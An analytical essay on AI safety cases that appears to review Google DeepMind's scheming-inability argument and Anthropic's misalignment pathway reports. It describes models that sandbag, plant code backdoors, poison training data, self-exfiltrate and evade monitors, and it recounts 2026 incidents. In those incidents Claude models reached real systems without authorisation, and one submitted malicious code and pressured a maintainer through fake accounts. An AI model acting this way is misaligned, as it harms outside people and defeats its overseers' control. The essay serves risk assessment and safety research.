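The reviewers count the eleven awareness tests as about three distinct tests, because nine of them follow one pattern, in which the model must change a configuration file to complete its task. A model that understands its situation could also fail because it gives up too soon or handles its tools badly. Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers think two meaningfully support the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth, and they consider two others weak evidence against that claim. In one of those two, current models steered people towards a bad decision without detection 35–56% of the time, though the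 reviewers add that this test measures persuasion more than stealth.

Phuong and colleagues acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They had few human results to compare with the model's, and they describe some of their pass marks as "somewhat arbitrary".

The argument works if the model lacks either stealth or awareness, which can make the test results look more reassuring than they are. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the developer can be 99% sure that the model lacks at least one. But a model that deliberately underperformed would probably do so on both sets of tests, and poor tools could also lower both scores. If the two judgements would always be wrong together, the developer can be only 90% sure.

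### How the reviewers worked

Each of the six reviewers spent about a day a week on the project for three months, around four person-months in all. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they began and had the chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had less contact with Google DeepMind than METR had with Anthropic in its reviews of that company.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021. Bloomfield helped to design the review. Under this method, a developer presents a case as claims, arguments and evidence, and must justify each step from one to the next. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. The case is complete only when no credible doubt that could change its conclusion remains. If the developer cannot remove a doubt, it must assess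 the remaining risk and explain why that risk is acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) had already applied the method to frontier AI.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter a developer's tendency to look for confirmation. They also judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one. The company cites the case in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the paper could also have been exploratory research, in which case some of their complaints matter much less. For example, they found no hazard log or numerical risk target. These omissions are serious in a deployment case but normal in a research paper. The reviewers also praised the paper for setting out its argument and several of its weaknesses more openly than most public justifications for releasing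 a model.

The reviewers could not establish exactly which system the case covered. "Internal deployment" might mean Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The tests mainly examined the model by itself, but the model was only one of eleven components in the realistic deployment the reviewers sketched, which also included memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. Stored notes or background documents could give a model information that it failed to discover during a test.

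### What counts as severe harm

In its scheming case, Google DeepMind says that the model cannot cause severe harm but does not define "severe". In a separate paper, the company's researchers describe severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leave the exact threshold to society. The company's cyber threshold also depends on the word "severe". The reviewers therefore defined severe harm themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They based this definition on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale for national risks.

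Safety engineers have made a similar complaint about the wider literature. Feakins and colleagues say that developers must define hazards clearly and treat them consistently, and they find it unclear which hazardous events a frontier AI developer should identify. One influential paper on AI safety cases focuses on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, while Buhl and colleagues consider a broader range of hazards. In a preprint passage that does not appear in the published version, Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model with a badly specified goal. They ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only when it causes billions of dollars in damage, or only when the model is superintelligent and scheming, and who decides.

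Their own vocabulary partly answers this, because Guide 51 counts the size of a harm as part of the risk, not the hazard. A badly specified goal is therefore a hazard whether it could cost a thousand dollars or a billion. The confusion begins when writers include a minimum size of harm in the definition of the hazard. Feakins and colleagues also let a developer choose between two definitions of deceptive alignment, a form of scheming, in their sample argument. That is reasonable in a template, but the developer has to choose one for a finished case.

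### Whether severe harm needs stealth

For the stealth condition, Phuong and colleagues argue that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers call this an intuitive analogy and find no case studies or formal threat modelling to support it. The analogy assumes that oversight of employees has worked, that companies will watch AI at least as closely, and that AI resembles people in the ways that matter. Google DeepMind itself gives reasons to doubt the last two assumptions: a company might save money by watching AI less closely, and AI can act faster than people and has more opportunities to cause harm.

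The reviewers dispute the first assumption by citing two incidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody at either company was hiding anything, and the reviewers conclude that access to a powerful system and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause the damage.

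Both incidents were accidents, however, and the case concerns deliberate covert action. An accident does not show that a model could deliberately get past the safeguards. How strong this evidence is depends on which claim the incidents are meant to refute.

The main claim in Google DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", does not mention scheming. The reviewers understood this breadth to be intentional, on the assumption that oversight would stop severe harm whether or not the model was scheming, although elsewhere they infer that the case was meant to cover only misalignment. The CrowdStrike incident is a good counterexample to the broad claim, because ordinary oversight failed to stop a harmful change that nobody had tried to conceal, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that a model needs stealth to cause severe harm *by scheming*.

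The counterexamples also depend on the reviewers' definition of severe harm. They set a minimum of $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. They write that the CrowdStrike outage caused losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone, but the article they cite has "up to £2.3bn" in its headline, an upper estimate. Neither incident comes near OpenAI's minimum for severe harm. Google DeepMind could reasonably reply that it meant something worse than a software outage, but it can't expect reviewers to know that when its safety case doesn't define severe harm.

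The accidents do weaken the argument for *top human-level* stealth. If an honest mistake can pass review, so might a deliberate change that looks like one. But a saboteur must also find a change that will both pass review and cause great damage. Companies install many updates that do no such harm, so a rare accident does not show that anybody could cause one at will. Finding such a change takes technical skill and knowledge of the system, which are closer to situational awareness than to stealth.

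A saboteur also needs more stealth when its plan has more covert steps. Suppose each step has a 50% chance of escaping notice, independently of the others. A one-step plan would go unnoticed half the time, but a ten-step plan would go unnoticed only about once in a thousand attempts. To complete the ten-step plan unnoticed 60% of the time, the saboteur would need a 95% chance of escaping notice at each step. Top human-level stealth may therefore be necessary for a long campaign but not for a single damaging change.

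A third incident in the review fits the case better. The reviewers mention the French bank Société Générale only in passing, as another example of harm without top-level covert behaviour. A trader there deliberately hid unauthorised positions, and in 2008 the bank lost billions of euros, more than the reviewers' minimum. The incident is evidence that ordinary oversight can miss a determined insider. But because the trader concealed what he was doing, it supports lowering the stealth threshold rather than removing the stealth condition.

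The reviewers also mapped four routes to severe harm and judged which abilities each would require.

| Route | Stealth | Situational awareness | Reviewers' view of plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens the safety systems that will later guard its successors | Generally unnecessary | Probably necessary | Low to moderate, and rising |
| Staff rely on AI so much that they lose the ability to oversee it | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | High without strong oversight |
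| A misaligned model causes severe harm directly | Less than the case assumes | Less than the case assumes | Low to medium-high, depending on the harm |
| An employee's mistake gives a model too much freedom or access | Helpful | Helpful | Moderate without extra defences |

The second and fourth routes do not require a misaligned model, so they count only against the broad claim. The first is a more direct challenge because the model undermines its overseers on purpose. The reviewers think it could usually do so without stealth, since people could not reliably check the volume of code that AI produces. If they are right, the stealth condition fails even for some deliberate sabotage. However, the plausibility ratings are the reviewers' judgements, and the reviewers did not measure how many harmful changes human code reviewers would miss.

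The awareness condition has stronger support, but its threshold is uncertain. Phuong and colleagues cite expert consensus and two works. The reviewers agree that these sources support the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but find nothing in them to justify setting the minimum at "basic" awareness. One of the works also discusses failures that require no awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in its training rewards.

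The reviewers propose that the developer show that the model lacks both abilities. In the earlier example, with 90% confidence that each ability is absent and independent judgements, confidence in the result would fall from 99% to 81%. This stricter argument would cover a model that needs only one of the two abilities to do harm, but not the second and fourth routes, which need neither. The reviewers therefore recommend that Google DeepMind either narrow its claim to harm by scheming or add arguments about the other routes.

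### How strongly the tests support the claims

The reviewers used confirmation theory to weigh the test results. It compares how probable a result would be if a claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. The ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

Suppose a reviewer is initially 50% confident that a model lacks dangerous stealth, and a model without dangerous stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time. If a model with dangerous stealth would fail only 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 19, and a failure raises the reviewer's confidence to 95%. If a model with dangerous stealth would fail half the time, because it underperforms on purpose or the tests miss its strengths, the ratio is 1.9 and a failure raises confidence only to about 66%.

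The reviewers used a verbal scale, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of publishing numbers of this kind. They thought the probabilities were too subjective, and the tests were too similar to treat as independent.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming needs | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
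| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks enough awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

The safety case depends on claims about what the model could do in use, but the evidence for these is weaker than the evidence for claims about test performance. These ratings are the judgement of two of the six reviewers, who found the exercise useful for examining the evidence from different angles but its results "not directly useful". The reasons for the ratings are more informative than the labels. For example, most of the awareness tests cover a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up through memory over many sessions.

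### Three counter-cases

A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. The reviewers wrote three, but did not try to show in any of them that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

The reviewers' first objection is that Google DeepMind cannot rule out sandbagging and gives no argument that behavioural tests alone are enough. They add that systems capable of severe harm typically have to meet failure rates of around one in a billion, which no known method can establish by testing a system from the outside. By the 3/n rule, that would take about three billion trials without a failure. This standard is stricter than the one Google DeepMind set itself, because it claimed no such failure rate, only that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming.

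Sandbagging is a particular problem here because a model has to recognise a test before it can fail it strategically, and recognising a test is a form of situational awareness. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models sometimes correctly recognise a scenario as a test, and typically act more safely when they do. A test about configuration files could easily miss this kind of awareness. Still, recognising a test takes much less than planning sabotage, and the finding is not evidence that the models sandbagged on the sixteen tests. Behavioural tests also can't distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it but doesn't act on it, though evidence from inside the model might.

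The second and most damaging counter-case concerns human oversight. The stealth threshold depends on what overseers can catch, yet Google DeepMind does not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. Reviewers may grow tired, trust the model too much or face more output than they can read. If AI also helps write the monitoring software, a misaligned model could weaken the oversight that the case relies on.

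This dependence makes it unclear what kind of argument the case is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes an inability argument from a control argument, in which the system could cause harm but outside controls prevent it. The stealth condition is partly a control argument. If a company halved the number of people who check its code, a model could become able to cause severe harm without any change in the model or its test scores. The developer would then have to reopen its "inability" case.

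The third counter-case is that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it. A good result for one version is weak evidence about the next if the company does not control its updates, and even good tests are unreliable if the model can tamper with the software that runs them. The reviewers also want evidence of competent staff and of managers who will resist commercial pressure. Feakins and colleagues make the same point about aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". This counter-case is fair if Google DeepMind meant to justify a deployment with the paper alone, but the company may have further evidence in internal documents that the reviewers did not see.

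### Later uses of the argument

Google DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months. The reviewers warn that any such period is risky, because the case relies on models lacking some abilities that developers are working to improve. Planning and understanding what other people know make a model more useful, but they also contribute to stealth.

When Google reused the argument for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it worded the claim more narrowly, saying that models need both abilities to cause severe harm "via the three threats we expect to be important". Accidents like CrowdStrike's do not refute this pathway claim, but it does not rule out other routes to severe harm.

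In the same report, Google relied on the inability argument to decide how seriously to take evidence of deception. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare situations, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked sufficient stealth and situational awareness. The stealth and awareness scores came from a similar, earlier version of the model. Google used the argument this way even though it called its approach to misalignment exploratory and gave that approach no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

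*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* gives another reason not to rely on the models' good intentions if their abilities improve. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when a more adversarial automated tester ran them. Gemini 3 models also showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models. Researchers designed the scenarios to test for sabotage, so the rates don't indicate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

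In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind described its misalignment levels as "intended for illustration only". Version 3.1, from April 2026, gives stealth and situational awareness a formal role. A model now reaches a tracked level when it could get around "basic oversight mechanisms" and the company can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. Google DeepMind then periodically assesses the model's risks, including those from high-risk use inside the company. These assessments can consider the model's tendencies and the company's defences as well as the model's abilities.

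This answers part of the criticism, because the reviewers had recommended a lower threshold or better evidence about oversight, and getting around basic oversight sounds easier than matching the stealth of the most skilled humans. Google DeepMind published the new framework ten days before the date on the review, so it was not responding to the published version, though it may already have seen the draft. The first step of the original argument remains, because Google DeepMind still accepts the risk from any model that reaches none of its levels.

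Barrett and colleagues tested whether another company could build on the 2025 case. Their fictional firm, RobotCorp, first planned to use Gemini 2.5 throughout the business and to rely on Google DeepMind's argument for the risk from scheming. They found defeaters they could not resolve and withdrew the assumption about oversight that they had taken from the original case. They then limited the plan to a coding agent for the product team and added controls around it. Finally, they replaced the decision to deploy the agent with a decision to pay for more controls and evidence. Stephen Barrett led both this project and the review, so this is not independent confirmation of the review. It does illustrate a practical limit of the argument, because RobotCorp would have had to show that its own staff could catch what Google DeepMind's staff were supposed to catch. Barrett and colleagues say that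 customers would benefit from safety cases they could build into their own, and that frontier developers do not currently provide them.

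## Lists of pathways and the risk they leave out

Google DeepMind used one argument, about what its model could not do, to try to rule out severe harm from scheming. Anthropic has instead listed specific ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe and assessed each one. Its 2025 and 2026 reports make the fullest public use of named pathways. The latest, from August 2026, also includes an explicit term for the risk from pathways not on the list.

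### Four reports and their lists

Anthropic (2025) published its first list of pathways in October 2025, in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Bowman (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that Anthropic spent six months on the analysis, gathered information from hundreds of people and chose nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Bowman says current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them, so the company could not base its whole case on the models being unable to cause harm.

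The pilot began with general evidence about the model, including capability tests, alignment audits and monitoring data. Anthropic found this evidence strongly reassuring about pathways that would require the model to act reliably and undetected for a long time, but less reassuring about others. Anthropic then assessed the pathways one by one. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". The conclusion extended to Claude Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, newer models already on sale.

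Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) had committed to writing a case about misalignment for any model that could fully automate entry-level AI research. The company judged that Opus 4.6 fell short of that level but wrote the report anyway, because ruling it out had come to require more subjective judgement than the company liked. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview against six pathways, which the company called "sufficiently representative". The August Risk Report again used eight pathways.

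| Report | Main models | Pathways | Rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 9 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 | Very low, but higher than before |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | 8 | Low |

The length of a list is a poor guide to the size of the risk, since an analyst can split one pathway into two or merge two into one. The August pathways fall into four pairs. The first pair damages safety research, the second helps later models, the third puts a model beyond its developer's control, and the fourth affects other organisations.

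| Pathway | Intermediate event |
|---|---|
| 1. Diffuse sandbagging on safety-relevant research | The model holds back effort across many projects, and safety research suffers |
| 2. Targeted undermining of safety-relevant research | A particular safety project produces a wrong or useless result |
| 3. Code backdoors to help future misaligned models | A later model can exploit a hidden weakness in software |
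| 4. Poisoning the training data of future models | A later model acquires aims that its developers would reject |
| 5. Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | A copy of the model runs outside the company's control |
| 6. Persistent rogue internal deployment | A copy runs inside the company without authorisation |
| 7. Undermining research at other large AI developers | Another developer's work goes wrong |
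| 8. Undermining decisions in major governments | A government acts on corrupted advice |

Like the precursor pathways in the external review of Google DeepMind's case, these events cause harm by making a later catastrophe more likely. To calculate the expected harm, an analyst needs to know how likely the event is and how much it raises the chance of catastrophe. If a model had a 1% chance of planting a backdoor, and a backdoor raised the chance of a later catastrophe by 2 percentage points, the pathway would add 0.02 percentage points to the risk. Testers can gather evidence about the chance of a backdoor, but how much it would raise the chance of catastrophe depends largely on models that nobody has built yet.

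### How the August report divides the risk

The August report starts from a total: the catastrophic harm that Anthropic expects from misalignment in the models it covers, after safeguards have prevented what they can. It divides this total into three terms:

total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk

Covered risk comes from natural misalignment, meaning misalignment that nobody created on purpose, that does harm by one of the eight pathways. Uncovered risk comes from natural misalignment that does harm by any other route. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system created deliberately, whatever the route. Uncovered risk is therefore the part of the remainder in the simple sum at the start that comes from natural misalignment.

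Anthropic then divides covered risk by the kind of misalignment behind it:

covered risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

Misalignment is known if the company has reason to think it probably exists. It is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing would be expected to reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to have plausibly missed them. Each of the three terms is then a product:

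term = probability that the misalignment occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated

Most of the report's numbered claims are about these factors.

| Kind of misalignment | Occurrence | Harm if it occurs | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
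| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low in combination with harm (Claim 4) | Low in combination with occurrence (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Anthropic describes the factors in words, but an example with numbers shows more clearly how they interact. Suppose that known misalignment is certain to occur and would cause 10 deaths a year if nobody intervened, and that safeguards leave 20% of this harm. It then contributes 2 expected deaths a year. Unknown pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of occurring and would cause 2,000 deaths a year, and safeguards leave 60% of the harm, so it contributes 12. Unknown context-dependent misalignment has a 10% chance of occurring and would cause 200 deaths a year, and safeguards leave 30% of the harm, so it contributes 6. Covered risk is 20 expected deaths a year, and 12 of these come from unknown pervasive misalignment, the least likely of the three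 kinds.

Many of the factors depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, by which Anthropic means the ability to undermine oversight intentionally. Not having seen a certain kind of misalignment is good evidence that it is absent if models lack covert capabilities, but weak evidence if they have them. Anthropic accepts that several other claims would also fail if models had this ability. In the example, if the failure of Claim 1 raised the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment from 1% to 10% and the unmitigated share from 60% to 90%, that term would rise from 12 expected deaths to 180.

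The unmitigated share has to be a share of harm, which can differ greatly from the share of incidents. If safeguards stop nine incidents that would have caused one death each but miss one that causes 91 deaths, they have stopped 90% of incidents and 9% of the harm. For most reversible threats inside the company, Anthropic argues that a model would probably have to try many times to do catastrophic harm, and that staff would detect at least one attempt and respond. This reasoning doesn't apply to harm that a single attempt could cause, and the report treats irreversible threats separately.

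Anthropic defines misalignment as "severe", the word used in the table, if it could contribute to one of the priority pathways. The three kinds therefore account for all covered risk, because misalignment that cannot contribute to any listed pathway adds nothing to it. But a model could have a dangerous disposition that does not count as severe because it could cause harm only through an unlisted pathway. Mowshowitz worries that definitions like this one encourage people to treat the chosen threats as the only ones that matter.

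He calls the formulas accounting identities, which are true but not obviously useful when nobody can measure the terms. They do make it easy to see where the evidence is thin. Covered risk has three terms with three factors each, and five claims address it. Uncovered risk is addressed by Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", which rests mainly on how carefully the company looked for pathways and on its arguments about those it found. Engineered risk is addressed by Claim 8, which relies on misalignment being hard to engineer undetected and on a lack of people who would want to cause catastrophe that way. Mowshowitz replies that somebody could introduce a flaw for a modest purpose and cause something much worse.

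Even the total covers only harm from misalignment and leaves out other harm from the model, such as harm from careless code, which Anthropic counts as "honest mistakes". Mowshowitz reports an objection from Nate Soares that this distinction is hard to maintain, because a careless model might set up other AI agents, or train a new model, so badly that the result is misaligned even though the first model wasn't.

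### Whether eight pathways can stand for the rest

METR reviewed two versions of the February argument. In its review of the first, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but called several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a March version, also agreed that low risk on all eight pathways indicates low risk overall.

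That inference could hold because the eight pathways include nearly every serious one, or because they resemble the ones left out. Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently representative" suggests the second reason, which requires less of the list. But eight is a small sample. If an analyst drew eight pathways at random from all possible ones and found them all safe, up to 31% of the full set could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence. Anthropic's analysts also chose the pathways they could think of rather than drawing them at random.

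The inference from listed pathways to unlisted ones is stronger when the listed pathways are safe for a common reason. If tests showed that a model had no harmful aims of its own, that would lower the estimated risk on every pathway that requires such aims, including unlisted ones. Strong security around the model's weights, by contrast, may make self-exfiltration unlikely, but it does not make the model less likely to give a government bad advice. How far each of the eight verdicts applies beyond its own pathway therefore depends on whether it rests on a fact about the model or on a safeguard built for that pathway.

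Mowshowitz objects to the second kind of evidence. He considers the list useful, even necessary, but not sufficient to rule out other threats. A developer who lists eight threats and explains how it has dealt with them has shown little about a ninth, he argues, unless the eight are a "held out test set". Machine-learning researchers use such a set, made up of examples kept out of a model's training, because a model can do well on familiar examples and badly on new ones. Anthropic designed its safeguards with the eight pathways in mind, so its success on them is like a score on the training examples.

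The objection is weaker against evidence that wasn't built around the list, such as general tests of the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz doubts the threat model even there, because many of the pathways seem to him to require an almost cartoonish villain, a model that sets out to cause lasting damage. He contrasts them with recent events at OpenAI that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the damage, he says, was a side effect of models pursuing something else, and it included corruption of OpenAI's training process. Corrupted training could undermine safety research as badly as deliberate sabotage, even if no model meant to target that research.

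### The incidents of summer 2026

The incidents Anthropic disclosed that summer offer a more direct check on its list. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, found in August, that dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. In all four, an outside partner had built the test and the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

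AISI reported a separate incident on 4 August. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says that no harm resulted. In all these tests, the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

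None of the incidents fits the list well. The models weren't holding back effort, since they were trying hard to complete their exercises. They did not copy themselves or set up a lasting presence inside Anthropic. The malicious code looks like the third pathway, but that pathway is about helping future misaligned models, and Mythos 5 was trying to solve its current task. The August threat model also concerns a model that misuses its access within an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, whereas the victims in these incidents were outsiders.

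Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier documents about its models. In the terms of the August formula, known misalignment acted through a pathway that was not covered.

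The incidents count against the idea that the eight pathways represent how misaligned models behave, because the Claude models that reached outsiders' systems without permission did so by a route that the list omits. The incidents do not refute the claim that uncovered risk is low, because that claim is about catastrophic harm and the damage fell far short of that. In the four cases from its partner's tests, Anthropic judged the actions misaligned but narrow in scope, since the models kept trying to solve their exercises throughout.

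They also weaken one of the reassurances in METR's review. When METR cited weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident, the January case had already happened, but nobody had found it. METR's statement was accurate, since that case came from a test and not from public use. But how reassuring a lack of known incidents is depends on how well people have looked for them.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the August report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, notes that cyber risk has no threat model of its own in the report, although it accounted for most of the changes. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the AISI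 incident when it published the report.

The change makes sense as a loss of confidence in the argument. Anthropic thought its claims probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. For example, the Hugging Face hack made it less confident that a model would become pervasively misaligned only if someone deliberately trained it to be. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1% if the safety argument is sound and 5% if it is not. A company that is 99% sure of its argument should estimate the risk at about 0.15%. If surprising events reduce that confidence to 95%, its estimate should rise to about 0.35%, even though the figure for each pathway is unchanged.

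An overall rating of "very low" was hard to defend even without the incidents, because the report rates engineered risk as "low" and a sum of risks cannot be smaller than one of its terms. Mowshowitz makes this point and is inclined to call the overall risk "medium". He adds that the labels have no strict definitions, so choosing between them is partly a matter of impression.

### What people miss when a branch is missing

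A reader of a risk report usually has to judge a list that someone else wrote. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people do this. They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism. A seventh branch was labeled "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

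Other participants saw a version with three of the six branches removed. The problems on those branches then belonged under "all other problems", so the estimate for that branch should have risen by the share that the first group had given to the missing ones.

| Participants and missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
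| General participants: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| General participants: battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Car mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first pruned group moved only about a sixth of the missing share into "other". The mechanics did better but still moved only about two-fifths, even though diagnosing cars that would not start was part of their job. Both groups gave most of the missing share to the branches still shown. In a related experiment, participants gave a branch more weight when the researchers split it into two.

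Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that the participants may have remembered some of the missing causes but counted them under the listed branches, which were ambiguous. Someone who remembers a fault in the starting system, for example, may file it under "battery" if that is the nearest heading. If so, the participants were less careless than they seem, but their estimates for "other" were still too low.

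The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI, because Fischhoff and colleagues removed branches they knew to be important, while a company tries to include every pathway it considers important. The direction of the error probably does carry over, since eight detailed pathways take up most of a reader's attention and "uncovered risk" is a single heading with nothing under it. The researchers also had the full tree and could calculate the right answer, which no reviewer of an AI safety case can do.

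### Completeness after the Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers argued over the same problem after the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The study, led by Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor each year. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that disabled many of the plant's emergency cooling systems. Critics saw the fire as the kind of event that analysts do not include in a fault tree beforehand.

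A group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It reported in 1978 that fault trees and event trees were sound methods, but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not tell whether the estimated probability of an accident was too high or too low. It also concluded that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense", and that analysts should aim to show with reasonable assurance that they have omitted only small contributions to the risk. Three years later, Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category included those omitted contributions in the sum.

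In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said that it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had by then run for fewer than about 500 reactor-years. At the study's figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melted core in that time was at most about 2.5%. The accident suggested that the study's figure was too low, although a single accident could also have been bad luck.

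Whether the accident had been on the list depends on how the list is interpreted. The study had analysed small losses of coolant, and the accident included one, through a valve that stuck open. But the operators then misread the state of the plant and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had mostly considered operators failing to take necessary actions, and gave little attention to operators taking harmful ones because they misunderstood the situation. The code that Mythos 5 submitted raises the same difficulty, because a broad reading of a pathway includes the event and a narrow one does not. An analyst who reads pathways narrowly when estimating their probability, but broadly when checking whether an incident was foreseen, will always conclude that the list was complete, even if the estimate did not cover the incident.

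### Ways to put a limit on the remainder

The Lewis group's standard, that only small contributions should be missing, requires evidence about things that are not on the list. Such evidence can come from a second list, drawn up independently. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation applies to two lists:

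estimated number of pathways = (length of list A × length of list B) / number on both lists

If one team names 8 pathways, another names 10, and 5 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 16. Together the teams have named 13 different pathways, so about 3 are missing. If only 2 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40, and about 24 are missing. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every pathway is equally easy to think of. Safety researchers read the same papers, so their lists overlap more and the method underestimates how many pathways are missing. The estimate also doesn't measure risk, and a single missing pathway could account for most of it.

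METR's reviews do not provide a second list, because they start from Anthropic's. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review of the August report as relatively lightweight and based solely on that report. METR also did its own assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This assessment is closer to independent, but it concentrates on rogue deployment, which is already on Anthropic's list. It can correct the estimate for that pathway, but it wasn't designed to find new ones.

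Mowshowitz's objection suggests a different test. One team could write attack scenarios and keep them from the people who build the safeguards, and the company could run the scenarios as exercises. If the safeguards stopped all of 20 secret scenarios, the company could be 95% confident that they would stop at least 86% of scenarios of that kind. To raise the 86% to 99% at the same confidence, the safeguards would have to stop all of about 300 scenarios. Each scenario can be used only once, since the builders will prepare for it afterwards. Like any test, the exercise covers only scenarios that somebody has imagined.

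Surprises that have already happened do not have this limit. I. J. Good published a method in 1953, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how often the next observation will be of a new kind:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total number of events

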